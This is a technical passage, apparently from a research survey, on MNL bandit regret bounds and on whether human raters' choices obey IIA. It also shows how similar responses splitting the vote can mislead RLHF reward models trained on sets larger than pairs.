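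The bound for equal payoffs assumes that the weight of buying nothing, $v_0$, stays constant as $K$ grows. The general form is

$$\frac{\sqrt{v_0 K}}{v_0 + K}\; d\sqrt{T}.$$

If $v_0$ grows in proportion to $K$, larger sets no longer help. Chen and Wang assume this, so their lower bound doesn't fall with $K$.

Lee and Oh explain that larger sets help because they provide more information. When payoffs are equal, every extra product makes a sale more likely, so the seller always shows $K$ products and learns about all of them. When payoffs differ, the best set may have fewer than $K$ products, as in the example with A and B.

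But a simple calculation suggests that larger sets help mainly because mistakes cause less regret. Suppose the $K$ products shown all have the same utility $u$, whose true value is 0, so each has weight 1. A customer buys something with probability $K/(K+1)$. The derivative of this probability with respect to $u$ is $K/(K+1)^2$, which is also the Fisher information that one customer provides about $u$.

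| Products shown | Chance of a sale | Change in that chance per unit of utility | Standard error of $u$ after 100 customers | Change in the chance of a sale from an error of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Showing more products makes $u$ harder to measure, because almost everyone buys something. A mistake about $u$ also loses fewer sales for the same reason, and this second effect is stronger. The last column falls with $K$ exactly as Lee and Oh's formula does when $v_0 = 1$.

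When payoffs are unequal, the seller also cares which product the customer buys. A customer who is almost certain to buy something may still choose a product that earns little, so mistakes can remain expensive no matter how many products are displayed.

The later paper *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) covers both cases. It proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}$ for large $T$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the revenue from customer $t$. With equal payoffs, the variance in the example is $K/(K+1)^2$, or roughly $1/K$. With unequal payoffs, the variance need not fall as $K$ grows.

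### Removing the size of the parameter from the bounds

Lee and Oh's 2025 paper also deals with $B$, the bound on the length of $\theta$. Some earlier regret bounds contained a factor that could grow as fast as $K^2 e^{3B}$. Later work removed the exponential from the leading term but left powers of $B$ in it.

The new proof relies on how the curvature of the log-likelihood changes with $\theta$. If two parameters predict nearly the same utility for every product on show, the curvature at one is within a constant factor of the curvature at the other. This property is known as self-concordance. The algorithm therefore starts with single products whose utilities are still very uncertain. It continues until it has confined $\theta$ to a region where all parameters make similar predictions. Within that region, the seller can use the curvature at the estimate in place of the unknown curvature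 at the true parameter. The error in $\theta$, weighted by the information collected so far, is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{d \log t} + B\sqrt{d}$$

after $t$ rounds. The previous bound multiplied $B\sqrt{d}$ by $\log t \log K$. In the new one, the term with $B$ becomes the smaller of the two only once $t$ exceeds about $e^{B^2}$. At $B = 5$ that is 72 billion rounds, leaving out constants. A second algorithm refits $\theta$ to all past data by maximum likelihood and has a regret that depends on $B$ only through a logarithm, but each round takes longer to compute than the one before.

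When the number of products is finite, the dependence on $d$ can improve too. Han, Blanchet and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Confidence Regions and Optimal Algorithms*, obtained a regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ without a multiplicative factor exponential in $B$. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL*, extended this to sellers who also set prices, with a bound of $\sqrt{dT\log N}$ for $N$ products. This is smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$ only if $\log N$ is smaller than $d$. For a language model that writes 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is the number of possible responses and $\log N$ is about 2,200, so the improvement could easily disappear.

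Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, study a different problem in which $K$ counts a customer's possible reactions. A website makes one recommendation, and the customer might buy the product, save it for later or leave the site. Each reaction has a known payoff and its own unknown parameters. Their regret bound is

$$R\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\kappa_*}},$$

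where $R$ is the length of the vector of payoffs and $R^2/\kappa_*$ is the variance of the payoff under the best recommendation. They prove that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithms. The bound grows with $K$ because more reactions mean more parameters to learn, so it has no bearing on whether raters should see longer lists.

Boudart and colleagues also study MNL Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts over many steps. In their *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026), the logit formula describes how the environment moves from one state to the next, not how people choose, so the paper isn't evidence about learning from raters. In *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025), the formula does describe a user's choice among several items. The learner must also discover each item's long-term value,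 which a seller in the standard MNL bandit already knows.

### How training a model differs from selling products

RLHF usually has no equivalent of buying nothing. Boudart and colleagues cite language models as a setting where people have to state a preference. Buying nothing has a known utility of 0, and so a weight of 1, for every customer. This fixes the additive constant that raters' choices leave undetermined at each prompt. A seller needs to know the constant because it affects how many customers buy. If products A and B both have weight 1, two thirds of customers buy something. If both have weight 2, four fifths do, though buyers still split evenly between A and B. A developer usually doesn't need to know the constant, because the trained policy is the same whatever its value. But algorithms that wait for a customer to buy nothing would need a different reference option in RLHF.

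A seller knows what each product earns and has to learn only how often people will buy it. Purchases are both the seller's feedback and the seller's goal, whereas a developer uses raters' clicks only as evidence about utility, which the policy should maximise. Offering a single product of utility 4 instead of one of utility 5 lowers the chance of a sale only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so the seller loses very little, but the same mistake loses the developer a full unit of reward. Bounds that shrink because nearly every customer buys something therefore don't apply to the developer's goal.

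A seller loses sales by testing an unpopular product on customers, but a developer loses no more by showing a paid rater a bad response than a good one of similar length, because both take the same time to rate. The developer therefore has no reason to show good responses during data collection unless they are also informative. The seller also wants to please the same customers whose choices it observes, whereas a model's users may have different preferences from its raters.

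Finally, regret adds up losses during learning, while a developer usually cares about the quality of the final policy. A regret bound still implies a bound on final quality. If total regret is at most $d\sqrt{T}$, then using the choice from one of the $T$ rounds, picked at random, gives an expected loss of at most $d/\sqrt{T}$. The seller's bound for equal payoffs then becomes $d/\sqrt{KT}$, which matches the leading term for M-AUPO, the algorithm that selects responses for raters to rank. But M-AUPO improves with $K$ because a full ranking contains more information, while the seller sees only one purchase and improves because a sale becomes more likely.

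Equal and unequal payoffs still lead to different rates when only the final choice of set matters. In *Learning an Optimal Assortment Policy under Observational Data*, Han, Zhong and colleagues (2025) consider a seller who must use past sales to choose a set, without further testing. They use lower bounds on the weights instead of upper bounds, since no new customers will correct an overestimate. Let $n$ be the number of times past customers saw the least-shown product in the best set. The loss is of order $\sqrt{K/n}$ when payoffs are equal and $K/\sqrt{n}$ when they aren't, and no method can guarantee better rates. If the past sets were $T$ random sets of $K$ products, $n$ is about $TK/N$. The two rates then become $\sqrt{N/T}$ and $\sqrt{KN/T}$, so the guarantee doesn't improve with $K$ in either case.

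Small changes in the goal or the feedback can make a bound useless. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini (2026), in *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback*, study a learner who shows $K$ of $N$ items whose rewards may change every round. An item's chance of winning is proportional to its reward, and the goal is to maximize the total reward of the items shown. If the learner sees the winner and the total reward, the best possible regret is of order $K\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithms. If it sees only the winner and the winner's reward, regret grows in proportion to $T$ for every algorithm. This is because two reward patterns can have different best sets but produce the same feedback for every set, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The result depends on rewards changing between rounds. If rewards are fixed, the winners alone are enough to find the best items.

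### Dueling bandits are a closer match

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. The contextual version adds a prompt or other context in each round, which makes it very similar to collecting pairwise comparisons for RLHF. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives two common definitions of regret. If $y^*$ is the best response to a prompt and the learner shows $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average regret is

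$$u(y^*) - \frac{u(y_1)+u(y_2)}{2},$$

and the weak regret is $u(y^*) - \max\{u(y_1),u(y_2)\}$. If the best response has utility 3 and the learner compares it with one of utility 2, the average regret is 0.5 and the weak regret is 0. Both definitions measure lost utility directly, and neither needs a known revenue or an option to choose nothing.

For utilities linear in $d$ features, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) credits Bengs and colleagues with a regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm and several others use upper confidence bounds, as the seller's algorithms do. The algorithm in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) instead draws a plausible parameter at random in each round and acts as if it were true. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) treats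 the contextual dueling bandit as RLHF with a single step. It obtains a regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, averaged over a prior distribution of problems and omitting a term for how varied those problems are.

*Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) extends dueling bandits to larger sets. The learner can show up to $K$ of $N$ items, and its regret is the average amount by which their weights fall short of the best item's weight. For pairs, this is the usual dueling regret up to a constant factor. If the learner sees only the winner, regret grows like $N \log T$ regardless of $K$. If it sees the top $m$ items in order, regret falls by a factor of $m$. These results are for separate items rather than items described by features, but they support the calculation about sales. When the goal no longer includes making a sale, showing more items doesn't reduce worst-case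 regret if the learner sees only the winner.

Dueling regret is still not quite the right measure for a developer who pays raters. To keep average regret low, the learner must eventually compare the best response with itself or with others almost as good, even if comparing two weaker responses would be more informative. Dueling regret fits better when a chat service asks its own users which of two answers they prefer, because a bad answer then wastes the time of someone who needed a good one.

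### What carries over to preference data

The seller's confidence bounds apply to raters' choices after a change of variables. Suppose a rater picks the best of $K$ responses. Choose any one of them as the reference, $y_0$, and subtract its features from those of the others:

$$x_i = \phi(x,y_i) - \phi(x,y_0).$$

The rater's choice probabilities now match those of a customer who sees $K-1$ products with weights $\exp(\theta \cdot x_i)$ and can also buy nothing, with weight 1. Picking the reference response corresponds to buying nothing. The reference can change from prompt to prompt because Lee and Oh's 2025 bound lets the features differ in every round. Their proof needs features of length at most 1, so the developer may have to rescale the differences. The same substitution works at each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking.

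The arguments about curvature also carry over, because they concern the likelihood, not revenue. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, use one confidence bound both to reduce regret and to find the best option when losses along the way don't matter. The bound for each option depends on how variable that option's outcomes are, instead of on the least variable option. But they also prove that in the second task, the number of queries for some problems has to grow with a factor that can be exponential in the size of $\theta$, however sharp the confidence bounds are.

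Confidence bounds are valid only if some value of $\theta$ reproduces the raters' choice probabilities. In the seller's algorithm, for example, if a new product takes sales mainly from A, the average number of sales of A per run depends on whether the new product is on display. A then has no single weight to estimate, and more data would only narrow the confidence interval around a number that changes with which products are displayed.

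## Do human choices obey IIA?

Human choices often violate IIA. Experiments since the 1960s have found several ways a third option can change the odds between two others, and statistical tests on travel data reject IIA. Most of this evidence comes from people choosing products, gambles or ways of getting to work. How much of it applies to raters who read text depends on what causes each effect.

### Similar options split the vote

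The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *Categorize and randomize* (Sudano, 2025) credits Debreu and McFadden with the standard example. A commuter takes the train half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so they still take the train half the time and now take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the train over the blue bus have risen from 1:1 to 2:1. Under IIA those odds can't change, so Luce's formula gives each option a third, which implies that the company could cut the train's share from 50% to 33% by painting some of its buses red.

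In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky used the name "similarity hypothesis" for the general pattern that a new option takes disproportionately many choices from the options it resembles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites earlier studies that found this pattern in both individual choices and market shares.

People can show the similarity effect while still choosing the option with the highest noisy utility, as long as the noise isn't independent across options. A commuter who feels like taking a bus one morning will rate both buses higher. In the extreme case, the two buses always have the same noisy utility, so the commuter first compares the train with the bus and then picks a colour at random. Economists handle this with the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups. IIA holds within each group but not between groups. The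 modeller has to know or learn which options belong together.

Disagreement between people can have the same effect. If half of all commuters always take the train and the other half take whichever bus comes first, the shares are again 50% for the train and 25% for each bus. A similarity effect in pooled ratings is therefore weak evidence about how any single rater chooses.

### A worse option can help a better one

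Many models that give up IIA keep a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can't raise the share of any option already there. In the notation of Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, with the sets written as $S$ and $S'$,

$$P(a \mid S) \ge P(a \mid S') \quad \text{whenever } a \in S \subseteq S'.$$

Luce's model satisfies regularity because a new option adds weight to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. Every other random-utility model satisfies it too. Whenever $a$ has the highest noisy utility in the larger set, it also has the highest in the smaller set, so it is chosen from the smaller set at least as often. This holds for any noise distribution, including correlated noise, and for any mixture of people with different utilities. In 1977 Luce still described regularity as the one general property of choice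 probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

Huber and colleagues refuted it with what researchers now call the attraction effect. They asked 153 business students to choose among products described by two numbers. For example, one six-pack of beer cost \$1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost \$2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers then added a decoy that cost \$1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy is plainly worse than the first beer (the target), which has a higher rating at the same price, but not plainly worse than the second (the competitor), which costs more.

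Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9 points across six kinds of product. The gain was 13 points when the decoy was worse than the target on the target's weak attribute, as in the beer example, and 4 points when it was worse on the target's strong attribute. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference in the target's share was smaller, at 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspect that many of these students just repeated their earlier answers.

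They offer several explanations. A 20-point gap in quality may look smaller when the ratings shown range from 40 to 70 instead of 50 to 70. People may also compare options in pairs, and the target easily wins one of those comparisons.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a reason, and that one option clearly beating another is a good reason. Simonson tested this on 372 marketing students. In one problem, one car had a smoother ride and another used less fuel. The smoother car got 39% of the choices when only those two were offered, 62% when the set included a worse version of it, and 23% when the set included a worse version of the other car. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected their choices to be evaluated in class than among those who chose in confidence. Raters who know that a supervisor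 will check their work may be in a similar position.

Dominated options are a problem for Luce's model even without an attraction effect. If people always choose the target over the decoy, the utility gap between the two must be infinite. But people choose the competitor over each of them only some of the time, so its gap to each is finite, and two finite gaps can't add up to an infinite one. Luce avoided this problem by excluding dominated options from his theory. A developer who samples several responses from a language model can't easily exclude them, because some responses may be worse versions of others.

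### The middle option gains

Simonson also predicted and found a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle.

Two of the problems described a third option that nobody could choose. Students split evenly between an apartment 11 miles away in good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition. When the questionnaire also described an unavailable apartment 1 mile away in worse condition, 66% chose the one at 6 miles. The same two apartments were available both times, so a random-utility model predicts the same shares. In the problem about calculator batteries, changing the unavailable option reversed the majority. When the unavailable battery was a 10-hour one, 66% of students chose a 12-hour battery over a 14-hour one, but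 only 40% did when it was a 16-hour one.

A third option that people can choose will usually take some choices from the middle option. Simonson therefore predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other original option. Such a gain violates IIA but not necessarily regularity.

The table compares the effects. The first two rows are made-up examples (the second is the earlier pool of raters with two different utilities), and the last two are Simonson's results.

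| Options A and B, and what is added | Shares of A and B before | Shares after | Odds of A over B | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and blue bus; a red bus | 50%, 50% | 50%, 25% | 1 → 2 | holds |
| Two responses, two groups of raters; a third response | 50%, 50% | 28%, 44% | 1 → 0.65 | holds |
| Two cars; a worse version of A | 39%, 61% | 62%, 33% | 0.6 → 1.9 | fails |
| Two apartments; an unavailable one that puts A in the middle | 50%, 50% | 66%, 34% | 1 → 1.9 | fails |

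IIA fails in every row, but the remedies differ. In the first two rows, a developer could still assume that each response has a utility for each rater, while changing the noise model or allowing for differences between raters. This assumption can't work in the last two rows, because the value of an option there depends on what else people see.

A model that explains one of these effects doesn't necessarily explain the others. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) analyses two rules for people who pay limited attention to each attribute. Under the first rule, an option gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first. This rule obeys regularity, so it can produce the attraction effect only if the decoy also changes which attributes people consider. Under the second rule, an option gets credit for its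 rank on every attribute. This rule produces the attraction effect but can't produce the compromise effect.

### Does the attraction effect need numbers?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out in *The Limits of Attraction* that nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect described every attribute with a number. Their own studies varied how attributes were described.

| How people learned about the options | Studies | Significant attraction effects |
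|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers, plus a picture or a description in words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute that people saw, tasted, touched or read about without a number | 27 | 0 |

The clearest comparison presented the same gambles in two formats. When the researchers stated the chance of winning as a percentage, adding a decoy doubled the share of people choosing a risky gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they drew the chance as a shaded part of a wheel, the share rose from 24% to 26%. In a second study with smaller prizes, the share rose from 21% to 37% with percentages and from 34% to 35% with wheels. In some studies, the decoy seemed to reduce the share of the option it resembled. Adding a half-strength grape drink cut the share of people choosing regular grape from 53% to 39%, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

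Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with less artificial options. In one, 59 business students chose between magazine subscriptions, and a decoy raised the share choosing the more expensive one from 43% to 72%. When about 260 people at a picnic were given the same options, the share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it.

Earlier work partly defends the effect. Critics had suggested in the 1980s that it arose because the numbers meant little to students. Simonson replied that explaining the numbers weakened the effect without removing it, and that it also appeared when people played their chosen gambles for real money. Huber and colleagues had expected dominance to matter less in complex choices, where it is harder to notice. On this reading, the failures with photographs and tastes show the limits of the effect, since people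 can't use a dominance relation they don't notice. But that can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who tastes a half-strength drink next to a regular one can presumably tell which is worse.

Of these studies, the one most similar to rating text used short descriptions of Italian restaurants. One restaurant had superb food and inattentive waiters, another had ordinary food and flawless service, and the decoy had decent food and even worse service than the first. In the original 1998 study, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the restaurant with superb food from 38% to 61%. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 199 people and found 47% without the decoy and 49% with it. With a margin of error of about 14 points on that difference, the result makes the original 23-point gain look unlikely but is compatible with the 9-point average from 1982.

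Raters who read full responses see words, not scores, so the attraction effect is probably weaker for them than in the classic experiments. It could be stronger if the interface shows a number next to each response, such as a score from an automatic grader, or if one response is an obviously damaged copy of another. The dispute over the attraction effect doesn't apply to the similarity effect, which needs no numbers or dominated options.

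### Tests on large datasets

Experiments like these look for one effect at a time. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, built a model that can find many kinds of context effect in ordinary choice data. It lets every option on show raise or lower the utility of every other:

$$P(a \mid S) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(u(a) + \sum_{b \in S,\, b \ne a} c(a,b)\Big).$$

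Here $c(a,b)$ is the effect of $b$'s presence on the utility of $a$. If the train and both buses have $u = 0$, and each bus lowers the other's utility by $\log 2$, the weights of the train, the blue bus and the red bus are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The train's share is then 50% and each bus's is 25%, as in Debreu's objection. If all the $c(a,b)$ are zero, the model reduces to Luce's.

To test IIA, we can fit both models and check whether the richer one raises the likelihood by more than chance would. The richer model has $n(n-2)$ extra parameters for $n$ options, or 24 for six. In simulations with six options, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended, and it almost always detected real violations. When Seshadri and colleagues applied it to surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work and to the shops, it rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$.

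With thousands of observations, a statistical test can reject a model that is nearly right, so the gain in predictive accuracy matters too. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on choices held out from training. The paper's own model is a neural network whose layers add interactions among two, three or more options. The table converts the paper's results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose.

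| Dataset | Luce model | Effects between pairs of options only | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Travel to shops | 18% | 21% | 22% |
| Hotel rooms | 46% | 47% | 47% |

Effects between pairs of options account for most of the improvement. Limiting DeepHalo to low-order interactions barely changed its fit on the shopping trips.

These comparisons used only the identity of each option. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that use features such as price and travel time. Their results show how much of the Luce model's error comes from context. On 81,000 trips in London, a simple Luce model gave the chosen option a typical probability of 42%. RUMnet, a neural network for random utilities that ignores context, reached 51%, and DeepHalo reached 53%. So most of the gain came from allowing more flexible utilities and differences between people. On hotel searches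 from Expedia, the same three models reached 7.2%, 7.6% and 8.0%, and context accounted for about half of the gain.

Even that half may not be entirely due to psychology, because travellers weren't randomly assigned to sets of options. People who can drive to work differ from people who can't, and if they also feel differently about buses, the odds between bus and train will vary with whether driving is an option. The test then rejects IIA even if no traveller is influenced by what else is available. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) give the same warning about their own findings, such as that people shown sushi with more oil on average are more averse to oiliness.

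A fully general test is impractical for all but small problems. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Counting the ways IIA could fail gives a rough idea of why. A model that allows any choice probabilities in any set has 129 free parameters for six options and 9.4 million for 20. The model with effects between pairs has only 379 for 20 options, so it needs far less data, but a test based on it can miss other kinds of violations. A developer therefore can't realistically certify that raters obey IIA over all the responses a language model might write, but can much more easily measure how far a particular kind of third response shifts the odds between two others.

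### How to test raters who choose among texts

None of the datasets above records people choosing among written responses. PRISM, Community Alignment and the OpenAssistant rankings are obvious places to look for IIA violations in such choices, because people judge several responses at once. But a direct test must compare the odds of choosing one response over another across different sets, which is impossible if raters see each response in only one set, however much data there is.

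In an example from Seshadri and colleagues, people choose among three options with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Luce's formula implies odds of eight to one between the first two when they are offered alone. If context can matter, the data are consistent with any odds between those two. Full rankings don't solve the problem, because the rater can still see the winner while ordering the losing responses.

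Features offer a way to use such data anyway. In Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, the weight of each feature depends on the average features of the set:

$$P(a \mid S) \;\propto\; \exp\big((\theta + M\bar\phi_S)\cdot\phi(a)\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_S$ is the average feature vector of the responses on show and the matrix $M$ holds the context effects. If $M$ is zero, this is the linear reward model from earlier sections. Fitted to ratings of text, it could show whether raters care less about length when all the responses are long. But prompts that draw long responses may also be prompts for which raters want detail, and this model would mistake that for a context effect.

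An experiment avoids the confusion by assigning the sets at random. Researchers would take two responses, A and B, of similar quality to the same prompt. Some raters would see only these two. Others would see one of the following as well:

- a paraphrase of A, which should lower the odds of A over B if similar responses split the vote
- a damaged copy of A, for instance with a step missing, which should raise the odds if there is an attraction effect
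- a response that puts A in the middle, for instance on length, which should raise the odds if there is a compromise effect.

Other raters would see the mirror-image sets built around B. If IIA holds and the raters share a utility, the odds of choosing A over B are the same in every version.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in A's share from 50% to 59%, the average effect in the 1982 study, an experiment would need about 480 raters per version. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of 3 points, it would need about 4,300. If a third of the raters choose the added response, the versions that contain it need 50% more raters, because only choices of A or B count towards the odds.

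Researchers could spread these ratings over many prompts, but they would have to compare the odds within each prompt. Suppose raters favour A by four to one at one prompt and B by four to one at another, so that A gets half of all choices. A third response is then added, and it takes half the choices at the first prompt and none at the second. Even if IIA holds exactly at both prompts, A's share of the choices between A and B drops to 40%, because the first prompt now contributes fewer of them.

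A change in the odds could still come from disagreement among raters. But if adding a response raises A's share of all choices, that violates regularity, and no mixture of raters with fixed utilities can produce such a rise. If the odds change but neither share rises, researchers would need the same raters to judge both sets to tell whether disagreement explains the change. Huber and colleagues found a smaller effect in repeated choices, which suggests that this test works only if raters have forgotten their first answers.

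The order of the responses on the screen also affects choices, and randomizing it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose responses A, B and C have weights 2, 1 and 1, and that appearing first triples a response's weight. With random order, raters choose A over B with odds of 1.69 when they see only those two, and 1.79 when they see all three. IIA seems to fail, although C affects these odds only by sometimes taking first place. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only screens on which A and B appear in the same positions, or by estimating the effect of position along with the utilities.

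## What does a reward model learn when similar responses compete?

A reward model can learn to favour responses that most raters would reject. This can happen when raters pick the best of several responses and the majority's favourites are nearly identical. The majority's choices are then split among those favourites, so each gets a small share, which implies a low utility under IIA.

### How a majority splits its vote

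Like the commuters in the bus example, a pool of raters can violate IIA even if no single rater does. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects a reward model. In the paper's simplest population, responses come in two types. Type 1 is preferred by 60% of raters and type 2 by the other 40%, and each rater picks at random among the responses of the type they want. Each rater is consistent, and their choices are the limit of Luce's model when the gap between the types is very large and the gap within a type is zero.

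The table compares this population with raters who share one utility and choose by Luce's formula.

| Responses shown | Shares from the two groups | Shares under one shared utility |
|---|---|---|
| One of type 1, one of type 2 | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Two of type 1, one of type 2 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% |

With these two groups of raters, adding a second type-1 response lowers the odds of the first type-1 response over the type-2 response from 3:2 to 3:4. The type-1 raters, who make 60% of the choices, now split them between two responses that suit them equally well, while the type-2 raters all still choose the type-2 response.

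If every set contains two type-1 responses and one type-2 response, a reward model fitted with Luce's formula reproduces the 30%, 30% and 40% choice rates exactly by scoring type 2 higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. If the model is fitted to pairs from the same raters, it scores type 1 higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. Collecting more sets of three would make the first estimate more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong.

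A small error in the reward can change the policy a lot. Suppose the reference policy produces type 1 80% of the time and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward gap of log(4/3) in favour of type 2 multiplies the odds of type 2 by $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18, so the share of type 1 falls to 18%. With the rewards from pairs, the share of type 1 would rise above 99%. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO fails under the same conditions, as we would expect because it uses the same likelihood.

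### How large a majority has to be

In practice, the number of responses of each type varies from set to set. Let $\zeta$ be the share of type 1 among the responses that the policy generates, and let the developer sample $K$ of them independently for each set. Xu and colleagues prove that for $K \ge 3$ and enough data, the reward model ranks type 2 higher if the share of raters who want type 1 is below

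$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

If both types had the same reward, Luce's formula would predict that, in sets containing both, raters pick type 1 at a rate equal to its average share of the responses. (Sets of a single type don't help estimate the difference in reward.) When raters pick type 1 less often than that, the fit has to give it a lower reward than type 2, even if they pick it more than half the time.

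The table gives the majority that type 1 needs before the reward model ranks it first.

| Type 1's share of sampled responses | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four | Sets of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| 95% | 50% | 65% | 73% | 86% |

When 80% of responses are type 1, a 60% majority preferring type 1 is exactly enough for a tie in sets of three and too small in sets of four. In pairs, a tie always takes 50%, because a pair that contains both types has one of each. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with these shares, policies almost always produced type 1 after training on pairs and type 2 after training on larger sets.

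Similar responses can also distort training on pairs if the method uses the policy's own probabilities as rewards. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a policy reflect the range of preferences in a population, sets the reward of a response to the log of its probability under the policy. To match a 60:40 preference, the policy has to make each type-1 response 1.5 times as likely as each type-2 response. If there are ten ways to write each type, the policy produces type 1 60% of the time, as intended, but if the number of ways to write type 2 rises to 100, that falls to 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase them. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration. DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it divides each response's probability by its probability under the reference policy, so the number of phrasings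 cancels.

### An experiment with simulated raters

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. The two training sets had 800 queries each. Each query in the first set contained one answer from each model, while each query in the second contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

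The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. For each query, they asked it to choose as someone who wanted either a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or an informative one (with probability 0.7). It picked an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time in both formats. The researchers then fitted reward models, built on a small version of PaLM 2, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

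The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The model trained on sets of four predicted fewer than half and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. In each set of four, GPT-4's three answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while GPT-3.5's concise answer gets 30%. If the raters shared one utility and preferred an informative answer by 70 to 30, Luce's formula would give the concise answer only 12.5% in a set of four. The model can match the observed 30% only by raising the concise answer's reward.

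The experiment shows that a real reward model fails as the theory predicts when the theory's assumptions hold. It provides much less evidence about how often they hold, because the researchers fixed the mixture of raters and put three similar answers in every set. They report similar results for other prompts but give figures for only one prompt. They support their claim that human preferences for text violate IIA with examples such as "cat" and "feline", not with data on people's choices. Votes split only if raters are nearly indifferent between the similar answers. If everyone who wanted an informative answer had agreed on which of the three was best, that answer would have received the whole 70%.

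Later work has tested the same loss, but not for this failure. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of DPO that applies Luce's formula to the winner of a whole set. Its answers beat the reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark 48% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary DPO, but both scored 41% after adjusting for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, it won 35.6% of the time, compared with 32.6% for DPO. However, a single reward model made every choice in the training data, so no groups of raters could split their votes. The results suggest that choices from larger sets are useful when they all reflect one utility, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' account.

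Developers use this loss on human choices, including the best-of-four choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A more recent example is *Mult-DPO*, Zhu and colleagues' method for recommender systems. Its likelihood is exactly Luce's formula when there is one liked item and several others. A catalogue can easily contain several items that appeal to the same users.

### Why sampled responses are often alike

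Developers usually sample the responses in a set from the policy they are training. If that policy already gives one kind of answer most of the time, most sets will contain several versions of it. In the earlier table, the threshold for sets of four rises from 50% to 73% as type 1's share of the samples rises from 50% to 95%. A policy that produces what the majority wants therefore makes it harder for the next reward model to detect that majority.

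This could undo progress when developers collect data in several rounds. Suppose 60% of raters want type 1, raters pick from sets of four, and the first policy produces both types equally often. The first reward model ranks type 1 higher, and training raises type 1's share to 95%. In the next round, raters choose from sets of mostly type-1 responses, so the new reward model ranks type 2 higher and training pushes the policy back toward type 2.

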